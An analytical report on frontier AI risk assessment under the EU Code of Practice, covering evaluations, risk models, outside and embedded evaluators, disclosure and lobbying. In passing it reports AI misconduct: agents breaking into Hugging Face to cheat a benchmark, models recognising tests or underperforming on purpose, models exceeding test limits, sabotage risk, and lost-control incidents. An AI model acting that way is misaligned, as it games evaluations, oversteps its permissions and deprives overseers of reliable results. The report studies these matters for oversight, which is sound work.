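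Testers now report far more about models recognizing tests than they did in mid-2025, but their results on the newest models have become harder to trust. A provider that reported low misconduct without checking whether the model recognized the test would omit something OpenAI measures.

### Risk modelling

The most detailed public risk models come from SaferAI, which began this work before the Code existed. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot study from March, SaferAI asked experts to turn scores on a hacking benchmark into probabilities. In December it published a general method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

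The researchers first estimate the harm that attackers would cause without AI. They divide an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and estimate how many attackers there are, how often they strike, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Experts then judge how these numbers would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The researchers also generate estimates with language models and compare them with the experts' estimates. They combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, which maps how each quantity depends on the others, and sample from it many times to produce a range of results with probabilities attached.

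At its simplest, the calculation is

expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each attack five times a year, succeed 4% of the time and cause €2 million of damage per success. The expected harm is €8 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 24, the attacks per group to six and the success rate to 6%, expected harm rises to about €17.3 million. That is an increase by a factor of 2.16 (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5), and the higher success rate contributes the most. If the experts can say only that the success rate would lie between 4% and 10%, expected harm would be between €11.5 million and €28.8 million.

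A provider could use such a model to decide where a safeguard would help most, and critics can see which number to dispute. But many of the numbers are still expert opinion, and nobody has yet shown that benchmark scores predict actual damage well. Adding estimates from language models does not solve this, because they may share the experts' mistakes. The approach also suits cybercrime better than loss of control, because there are many past cyberattacks to count and no comparable record for loss of control.

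### How providers argue that a model is safe

Providers now rely more often on a structured argument, sometimes called a *safety case*. It may claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm. OpenAI relies mainly on Astra's own good conduct to keep it from acting against its users' wishes. The company treats monitoring as an additional layer and says there is no substitute for a well-behaved model.

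Anthropic publishes separate reports on the risk that a model might act on its own to undermine the organisation that uses it. It released a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 links to a Sabotage Risk Report from February 2026. This is a clear advance in risk modelling over the system cards of spring 2025, because Anthropic now explains how such harm might come about and why it considers the harm unlikely.

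For models below its frontier, Anthropic argues largely by comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable existing model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, similarly argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had already judged very low, and that it shows no new worrying tendencies. This approach resembles the Code's exemption for models that are similarly safe or safer, and it could save a lot of repeated work. But an error in the assessment of Fable 5 could carry over to Opus 5, and the approach cannot be used for the most capable model because there is no more capable model to compare it with.

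A danger threshold can also contain a risk model. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises a change to Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people make these weapons. Now it must be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Mowshowitz points out that this is harder to reach, and objects that Anthropic assumes a shortage of such experts is the only obstacle that counts. He seems right that the change weakens the threshold, but the new wording is at least more specific. Stelling and colleagues criticise most Frameworks for vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift".

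### Risk estimation

Some providers quantify the severity of harm, but they rarely quantify its probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures are more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues found no company that said what probability of such harm it would accept. Cohere, a Canadian developer, rates the likelihood of different harms, but only in words, from "Low" to "Very High".

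Recent system cards still rely on adjectives to describe risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. That wording would fit an increase of a tenth as well as a tenfold increase. The percentages in OpenAI's Astra card are more precise, but they measure how often a model misbehaved in a test. Estimating risk from them would also require knowing how often such situations arise in use and how much harm would follow.

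The Code allows verbal estimates, so writing "very low" does not in itself breach it. But the Code also requires estimation to be at least state of the art, and since December 2025 an official has been able to point to SaferAI's models and ask why a provider offers nothing similar for cyberattacks. The provider could fairly answer that a made-up probability is no better than a verbal estimate. It could still give a range, as Hong and colleagues did, or at least state what probabilities "very low" covers.

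Without numbers, it is also hard to tell whether a company's judgement is good. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (thezvi), agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the company's assessment process "is breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. If Anthropic had published probabilities for events that happen fairly often, such as outsiders bypassing a safeguard within a month, critics could have checked them against what happened.

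The table puts the changes together. Its last column distinguishes the companies' own advances from those of government institutes and outside researchers.

| Step | Around mid-2025 | By September 2026 | Who made the advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Written questions, hacking exercises, a planning trial | A laboratory trial | Outside researchers, with industry money and help |
| | | Replays of real coding tasks | Provider (OpenAI) |
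| | | Simulated attacks on outside software | Government institute (AISI) |
| Elicitation | Leaders test versions that do not refuse | Tests of deliberate underperformance; otherwise little visible change | Provider (OpenAI) |
| Models that recognise tests | Limited reporting | Measured rates and checks on their effect | Provider (OpenAI) and outside researchers (Apollo) |
| Risk modelling | Short threat scenarios | Sabotage risk reports | Provider (Anthropic) |
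| | | Numerical models of cyberattacks | Outside researchers (SaferAI) |
| Risk estimation | Adjectives | Ranges with probabilities, though providers still use adjectives | Outside researchers (SaferAI, Active Site) |

### Classifying a model as dangerous as a precaution

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent that July, a week after the Code appeared. Both companies accepted the burden of these safeguards without proof that their models were dangerous enough to need them. A company that avoids a test to stay in a lower tier escapes that burden.

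Precaution can still be a way to avoid measuring. Suppose safeguards cost S, a conclusive test costs T, and the company believes the model is dangerous with probability p. If the test shows that the model is harmless, the company can drop the safeguards, so testing pays when

(1 − p) × S > T.

Suppose the safeguards cost €20 million and the test costs €3 million. If the company is 90% sure that the model is dangerous, the test would save it €2 million on average, which is less than the test costs, so it makes sense to skip it. If the company is only 50% sure, the test would save €10 million on average. A company that still declined to run it would be accepting a higher expected cost to avoid learning the result, perhaps because it feared having to repeat the test on every later model or finding that the model belonged in an even higher tier.

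Companies have less reason to test a model when safeguards are cheap. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes one model that the company sells in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. If restricting only the general version cost €4 million instead of €20 million, a company that was 50% sure the model needed the safeguards would save an average of only €2 million by testing, so it might reasonably skip the €3 million test.

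A company's actions after it applies a precautionary label are the best clue to its motive. Mougan and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle in EU law gives considerable weight to continuing evaluations until evaluators have adequate confidence in the risk estimate. On that view, the label should allow time for better tests. A prudent company would apply the full safeguards, say what evidence would make it lift them, and keep testing for the next danger level. One would suspect a company of avoiding evaluation if it stopped testing, used the label for model after model, or applied weaker safeguards than a measured result would have required.

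By this standard, the early biological cases look more like prudence. Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI helped with the laboratory trial, which investigated the question the companies had left open. OpenAI's handling of Astra is a clearer case. After the Hugging Face attack, the company decided that Astra might reach its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It tightened security and paused work that did not meet the new rules. By the time of release, the company was no longer uncertain, and its *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model meets the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

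"Critical" is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so a successor could be far more dangerous than Astra and still receive the same label, whether or not it was tested. To distinguish between the two, OpenAI would have to estimate how probable and how severe the harm from each would be.

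## What providers have published, shared and opened to outside evaluators

A provider that wanted to hold back risk assessment would keep its better methods private, while one that wanted to advance it would publish them and let outsiders check its results. Since July 2025, companies have done some of each. They also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to future duties.

### What providers must disclose

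The AI Office receives the full Model Report, but Measure 10.2 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*) requires the provider to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary", and the provider makes the first judgement about what is necessary. The summary need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and the provider may remove anything that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

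A signatory could probably meet this duty with a few pages. OpenAI's card for Astra, which gives the number of runs and the rate of misconduct for many of its tests, goes well beyond that. But OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed cards before the Code existed, so the Code cannot be the reason they started.

Outside evaluators can see more than the public. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), providers should give them adequate access under the Code, which may include access to a model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must keep what they learn confidential and be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider.

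It is now hard for a provider to justify avoiding outside testing by claiming that it searched and found nobody qualified. In 2026 the AI Office selected 20 organisations for a workshop on external evaluators, partly for their experience in evaluating models of this kind.

### Tools and tests that companies have shared

Anthropic has open-sourced two of its testing tools. With Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. One AI model then plays the user and simulates any tools, while another scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. Bloom, released that December, generates many scenarios to measure how often a model shows a single chosen behaviour, such as flattery.

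Both tools make it easier for the AI Office to ask other providers for similar tests, which a company worried about the ratchet would want to avoid. But they were also easy to release. AI models do most of the testing, so a requirement to use the tools would add little work for Anthropic. The tools generate new conversations on each run, so publishing them does not spoil them as it would spoil exam questions. Publishing a test for flattery also does not help anyone build a weapon.

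In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. The two companies published their results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first joint evaluation of its kind. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

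Anthropic and OpenAI each published criticism of the other's models. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially in response to harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at choosing which of several conflicting instructions to follow, but weaker at resisting some attempts to bypass their training. Models from both companies sometimes flattered users. GPT-5 was not yet available for testing, so the exercise could not delay OpenAI's most important release of that summer.

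Anthropic said it hoped to help establish "production-ready best practices". If two leading companies agree on a set of tests, they can directly influence what counts as best practice under the Code. But this was probably not the original purpose, because the results came only seven weeks after the Code appeared.

The two companies kept this cooperation separate from their commercial rivalry. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI had broken the terms of service, which ban using Claude to build a competing product. But Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models*.

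The companies also share methods through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its report on third-party assessments distinguishes between outsiders who check how a developer ran its own tests and outsiders who apply their own methods. The Forum advises developers to choose the timing and depth of outside assessment most likely to produce useful results. The report provides common terms more than a common test, and each company still decides how much outside scrutiny to accept.

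### Gaps in the public record

Several companies released models in the months before the duty applied on 2 August 2025 and published their cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August, some weeks after the release. Because all three releases came before the duty applied, haste is a more natural explanation than fear of a rising legal standard.

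A card can also appear on time but omit what a reader needs. In August 2025 a group of researchers published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its main requirements are that a developer explain how a test relates to a real threat, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, how people perform on the same test, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. A statement that a model remains below a danger threshold meets none of these requirements on its own. Anthropic's planning trial of May 2025 met the requirement for a human comparison, because some participants had access only to the internet.

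One broader measure of openness has fallen. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. The latest edition used different criteria and added companies, so part of the fall comes from these changes. Much of the index also has little to do with risk. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of the company reports in that edition, includes details such as whether the company's web crawler identifies itself to the sites it visits. A company could lose many points for not disclosing its training data even if it published everything about its biological tests.

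Even a detailed report can be hard to check. METR, a nonprofit, examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey, although Anthropic summarised the results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out, so readers still have to take a good deal on trust.

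### Terms for outside testers before the pledges

Outside testing predates the Code. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had all helped test o3. They received early versions as well as final release candidates.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes deeper access for GPT-5. Cyber and biology testers received versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the chain of thought, which helps them notice a model that underperforms on purpose. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be as dangerous as possible to see what an attacker could achieve. It asked outside reviewers to criticise the method rather than repeat the training, which few of them had the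 resources to do.

OpenAI then published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. A company trying to avoid the ratchet would be unlikely to do this, because officials could then ask it to make the changes it had rejected.

The contract excerpts in the same post are more restrictive. Testers could use their work for research but needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. Results from an unreleased model counted as confidential. One excerpt ended the duty of secrecy after two years for most information but not for trade secrets. OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results.

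An invented example shows why the right to approve publication matters. Suppose outsiders carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 30. The companies block half of these 30 reports, and 14 of the 70 favourable ones go unpublished for ordinary reasons such as lack of time. The public sees 71 reports, of which 15, or 21%, describe a serious problem, though 30% of the assessments found one.

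Readers often do not know whether an assessment has taken place, so they cannot treat a missing report as a warning. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy and covers the organisation's relationships with AI companies as well as the companies' technical data. An evaluator has to offer such protection to gain access, but it also makes a missing report harder to interpret.

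Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the same weakness across the industry. Companies grant access under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The study proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can do this yet. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would have more work if companies accepted the proposal.

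Access improved soon afterwards, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. Meta had refused to sign the Code, so at least one company had a reason to grant access that did not depend on being a signatory.

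The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was harder. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received, but acknowledged making some editorial decisions with the concern that a harsh experience might deter companies from inviting evaluators after the next serious incident.

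### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

The companies at first offered evaluators less freedom. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch them work or barring them from working at two AI companies at once. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

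Ten days later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

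Anthropic treats other evaluators more cautiously. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business at an AI company should fill this role. Faculty's work may still be useful to Anthropic, but an arrangement like this is hard to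 reconcile with the Code's definition of independence.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their access can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on the assessment. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a smaller evaluator, will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training.

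The arrangements with METR and Apollo are the easiest to compare:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
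| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI may redact evidence; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which at least lets readers know that something is missing.

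Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but does not think they keep Altman's promise. The projects are short, and none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

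The critics have good grounds for saying that this access doesn't let evaluators see what an employee can. It is fair to wait until the pilots end before asking whether OpenAI will widen it. One reason to doubt that it will is that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

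The Code offers such employees limited help. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities, but this does not cover reports to private evaluators.

### How the AI Office has responded

The AI Office began working on outside evaluation before the pledges. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which experts from 19 organisations discussed. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports that the experts suggested clarifying the scoring system and its criteria for financial and management independence. Such scores could make it harder for a provider to choose a friendly or inexperienced evaluator.

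On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to a second workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes the workshop's purpose as an exchange of views on the "current state of the art" in embedded evaluations. The Office wants to know what access evaluators should have, how long they should stay, and when a provider may redact or delay their reports. It particularly welcomes proposals from people who have carried out such evaluations.

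This invitation came only eleven weeks after Anthropic's pledge. The Office has not required any provider to host embedded evaluators, and the workshop may not lead to a requirement. But a practice that two companies adopted voluntarily is already under discussion as a possible "state of the art", the Code's term. Both motives depend on providers expecting this to happen. The details also matter commercially. If the Office takes METR's access at Anthropic as its model, OpenAI will have to give evaluators much more access. If it accepts something like Apollo's pilot, Anthropic will already exceed the standard.

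### Which reasons for secrecy fit the record

Companies may keep information secret to prevent misuse, guard trade secrets, keep their tests uncontaminated or avoid the ratchet. They may also want to avoid blame. Each reason should leave a different pattern:

| Reason | What a company would withhold | What it would still share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Dangerous details, mostly on biology and cyberattacks | Overall results, and the details with cleared experts |
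| Trade secrets | Model design, training methods, business plans | Test methods that reveal little about the product |
| Clean tests | Questions, answers and scoring keys | General methods and results |
| Ratchet | Better but costly methods, above all from officials | Familiar or cheap methods |
| Blame | Unfavourable findings and internal discussions | Favourable findings |

The risk of misuse explains some of the caution about cyber tests. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the limits of a test. Some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards, so a company has reason to be strict about who runs them and where. But the risk of misuse cannot explain why OpenAI's assessors are not allowed to read Slack, or why Apollo needs confirmation before publishing what an employee said about alignment.

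The need to keep tests uncontaminated explains even less of these restrictions. It is a good reason to hide answer keys, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. It doesn't justify hiding a company's general testing methods, and both OpenAI and Anthropic describe many of their tests publicly.

Trade secrecy is a much better explanation for what companies withhold. Anthropic opened its internal systems to METR but kept back the model architecture, which a rival could copy. The discussions about barring evaluators from working at two companies at once were also aimed at protecting trade secrets. But commercial secrecy is also the most respectable explanation a company with another motive could give. As one of Reuters' sources pointed out, the information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can be the same information that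 evaluators need to judge a risk.

Some of OpenAI's terms fit a wish to avoid blame better than a wish to protect trade secrets. An employee's remark that managers ignored a warning could help a plaintiff but not a competitor. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of lost control. But OpenAI has also published a good deal that embarrasses it, and it promised Apollo not to withhold data for being unfavourable.

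The ratchet explanation fits the public record worst. A company that feared the ratchet would hide its methods, but these companies have shared their methods more freely than anything else. Many of the shared tools are cheap, which is consistent with the ratchet. But staff from six companies also helped with the expensive laboratory trial, and Anthropic widely publicized its embedded evaluators, one of the most intrusive forms of assessment any provider has accepted. If Anthropic had wanted to keep officials from expecting the same of every later model, it could have invited METR without publicity. The ratchet also doesn't explain why Anthropic gave METR more than OpenAI gave Apollo, since both companies have signed the Code and face the same duty.

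This evidence is incomplete because outsiders cannot see a method that a company has kept completely secret. The AI Office is better placed to find one. A company guarding trade secrets can tell the Office in confidence what it hides from competitors, while a company avoiding the ratchet would hide a better method from the Office above all. Officials could therefore ask for a provider's internal test plans and compare them with its Model Report. A good method that appears in the plans but not in the report would be much stronger evidence of stalling than any redaction the public can see.

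## How providers have tried to influence what counts as good enough

A provider can also try to change the standard itself. The owner of the €3 million laboratory study might try to raise it by asking officials to expect such studies from everyone. A competitor that relies on exam questions might try to lower it by pressing for wording under which exam questions are enough. Either company might try to redirect it by persuading officials to judge everyone by the tests and report formats it already uses. A company acting on the leading motive would try to raise or redirect the standard, while one that fears higher duties or wants to save money would try to lower it.

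### From the third draft to the final Code

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, and more than 1,000 participants from industry, academia, civil society and governments contributed, according to Soder and Prović's *From Code to Compliance* (2025). The Code went through four versions. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) was the last before the final text of July, so comparing the two shows the late changes.

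| Subject | Third draft | Final Code | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Must keep risks within acceptable levels | Must also be state-of-the-art | Up |
| Risk analysis | "Rigorous", with state-of-the-art model evaluations | State-of-the-art evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation | Up |
| Risks beyond the four specified ones | Providers consider them | Providers must look for them | Up |
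| Outside scrutiny before release | Outsiders assess the risks, including by testing the model | Outsiders test the model | Down |
| Publication | Where necessary to assess and mitigate risks | The same condition | Little change |
| Employees who report risks | A separate commitment not to retaliate | One sign of a healthy risk culture | Down |

The first two rows may exaggerate the rise because they compare the main commitments. The third draft kept its detailed Measures in separate documents, so the drafters may have moved some existing detail into the main commitments. There is no public record of who asked for either change.

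The change in the third row is easier to trace. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that Members of the European Parliament wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen in March 2025, expressing "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the Act's rules on systemic risk. They objected most to the drafts treating risks to fundamental rights and democracy as optional. Four months later, the final text required providers to look for such risks. The letter may not have caused the change, since civil society groups had made the same complaint, but the change was what the critics wanted and went against the interest of any provider hoping for a short list of risks to assess.

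CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, complained in March 2025 that the draft Code still contained burdensome external risk assessments. The final Code kept the outside testers but narrowed their job from assessing the risk as a whole to testing the model. They can report what the model does, but they no longer get to question the provider's scenarios or its estimate of how many people would attempt an attack.

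The requirement was even broader in the first draft. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes that draft, which would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by, for example, the AI Office and other outside evaluators. The clause contained neither of the final Code's exemptions, and it allowed outsiders to review some of the provider's own evidence. The Decoder adds that the AI Act does not provide for such external audits. The final duty on industry is therefore weaker than the one first proposed, but stronger than the Act alone would have imposed.

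The change to whistleblower protection is harder to attribute to lobbying. Soder and Prović note that the final text only refers to the existing EU directive on whistleblowers, which probably would not protect employees in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The experts who chaired the drafting seem to have regretted this. In their statement accompanying the European Commission's final text, they mention "challenging legal constraints" and ask the AI Office to open its own channel for AI whistleblowers, with anonymous communication. If they thought the Code was the wrong legal instrument for such protection, they would have dropped it without any company asking. The loss still matters for risk assessment, because an employee may be the only person able to tell officials that a provider has a better test than the one it reported.

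In March 2025 the drafters announced that the Code would contain no key performance indicators, and said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. Removing the indicators made the Code less precise, but not clearly weaker. An indicator for biological testing might have set a minimum number of hours for expert red-teaming. Without such numbers, each provider has to argue that its methods are good enough, which favours companies with strong technical and legal teams. But providers would probably have treated fixed numbers as a maximum as well as a minimum, and a provider that met them could have ignored a better test.

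The drafters also softened the language on competition and innovation. The third draft called on the Code to encourage providers to "compete in and advance" the state of the art in safety governance, which comes close to describing the leading motive. It added that "we should support" the wider adoption of innovations that were equally safe but less burdensome. The final recital omits the word "compete" and states only that such innovations merit consideration. This gives slightly less support to a provider that hoped to see its own method adopted, though a recital guides interpretation and does not impose a duty.

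### What the lobbying record shows

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates Brussels lobbying, has made the most detailed case that companies weakened the Code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) summarises the group's finding that large technology companies put pressure on the Commission during the drafting. It also reports that the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

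The title of Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, refers to the providers' contact with the drafters. The third draft partly confirms this access, listing provider workshops led by the chairs as a separate stage of the consultation. Everyone could send written comments, and the second draft received 336 submissions, but a company that can explain in a meeting why a test is impractical has an advantage over a university that submits a form. The providers' access seems to have continued to the end. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly seen the final draft while Parliament had not been consulted.

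Campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). They alleged that consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. According to the third draft, the chairs themselves could not have financial interests in the industry.

All this is good evidence that providers had the opportunity to influence the text, but weaker evidence that they succeeded. The drafters had a good reason to meet providers separately, since only the companies know what a given test would cost them. The campaign groups want stricter rules, which gives them reason to read the changes pessimistically. A convincing case would match a company's request to a later change in the text. The narrowing of outside assessment comes closest, but even there the drafters kept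 most of what the industry had attacked.

The companies replied that the Code was still too strict. IAPP reports that CCIA called the final text too prescriptive, and Meta's Joel Kaplan claimed that it went beyond the Act. Both sides can be partly right, because the text became weaker in some places during drafting but still goes further than Article 55.

Opinion within the industry varied. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a commentary critical of the American companies, quotes Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, as saying that Europe's key problem is fragmented markets and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. Mistral was among the first to announce that it would sign the Code, but in July 2025 Mensch also signed an open letter in which European executives asked the Commission to delay parts of the Act by two years.

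The companies' public complaints were about cost, trade secrets, copyright and legal uncertainty. None of the leading providers appears to have campaigned openly for its own biological test or risk model to become compulsory for everyone, although the theory of raising rivals' costs suggests they would. They may have done so in the workshops, but a provider that wanted credit for leading on safety would have had little reason to keep such a proposal private.

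### The reasons for signing and refusing

Several companies explained their decisions in July 2025, and few of them discussed the quality of risk assessment.

OpenAI announced on 11 July that it intended to sign, provided the Code received formal approval. It used the announcement largely to promote its plans for AI infrastructure and adoption in Europe. Google followed on 30 July with more reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI in Europe. He cited departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets bears directly on assessment, because a Model Report has to explain how the provider tests its models.

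Anthropic's statement of 21 July best fits the leading motive. The company said that the Code reflected principles it had long supported, and connected the required Frameworks with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its danger thresholds and safeguards. It also wanted the rules to stay flexible, and named the Frontier Model Forum as a body that could help establish common evaluation standards. A larger role for this industry body would shift the standard towards what its members, including Anthropic, can agree on.

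Soder and Prović observe that the Framework required by the Code mirrors the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already drawn up, but adds specifics such as risk thresholds defined in advance. The two companies had therefore shaped the Code before drafting began, by having policies that the drafters could copy. This is the clearest example of early movers succeeding in influencing the Code. Their influence probably raised the standard for companies that had no such policy, and it spared OpenAI and Anthropic from having to adopt an unfamiliar structure.

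xAI signed the safety chapter alone and criticised the rest of the Code as harmful to innovation, in particular its copyright provisions. Its choice cannot reflect confidence in superior methods, since SaferAI rated its Framework below that of Meta, which refused to sign at all. More likely xAI found the safety duties tolerable, or thought them cheaper to meet through the Code than by inventing an alternative. The quality of a company's promises on risk assessment therefore does not predict well whether it signed.

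The European Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. How the Code is interpreted therefore matters to signatories, and companies have begun to offer their own interpretations. On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its existing safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Any regulated company would do this, but if officials accept such an account as a good example of compliance, other providers will have a reason to organise their assessments the same way.

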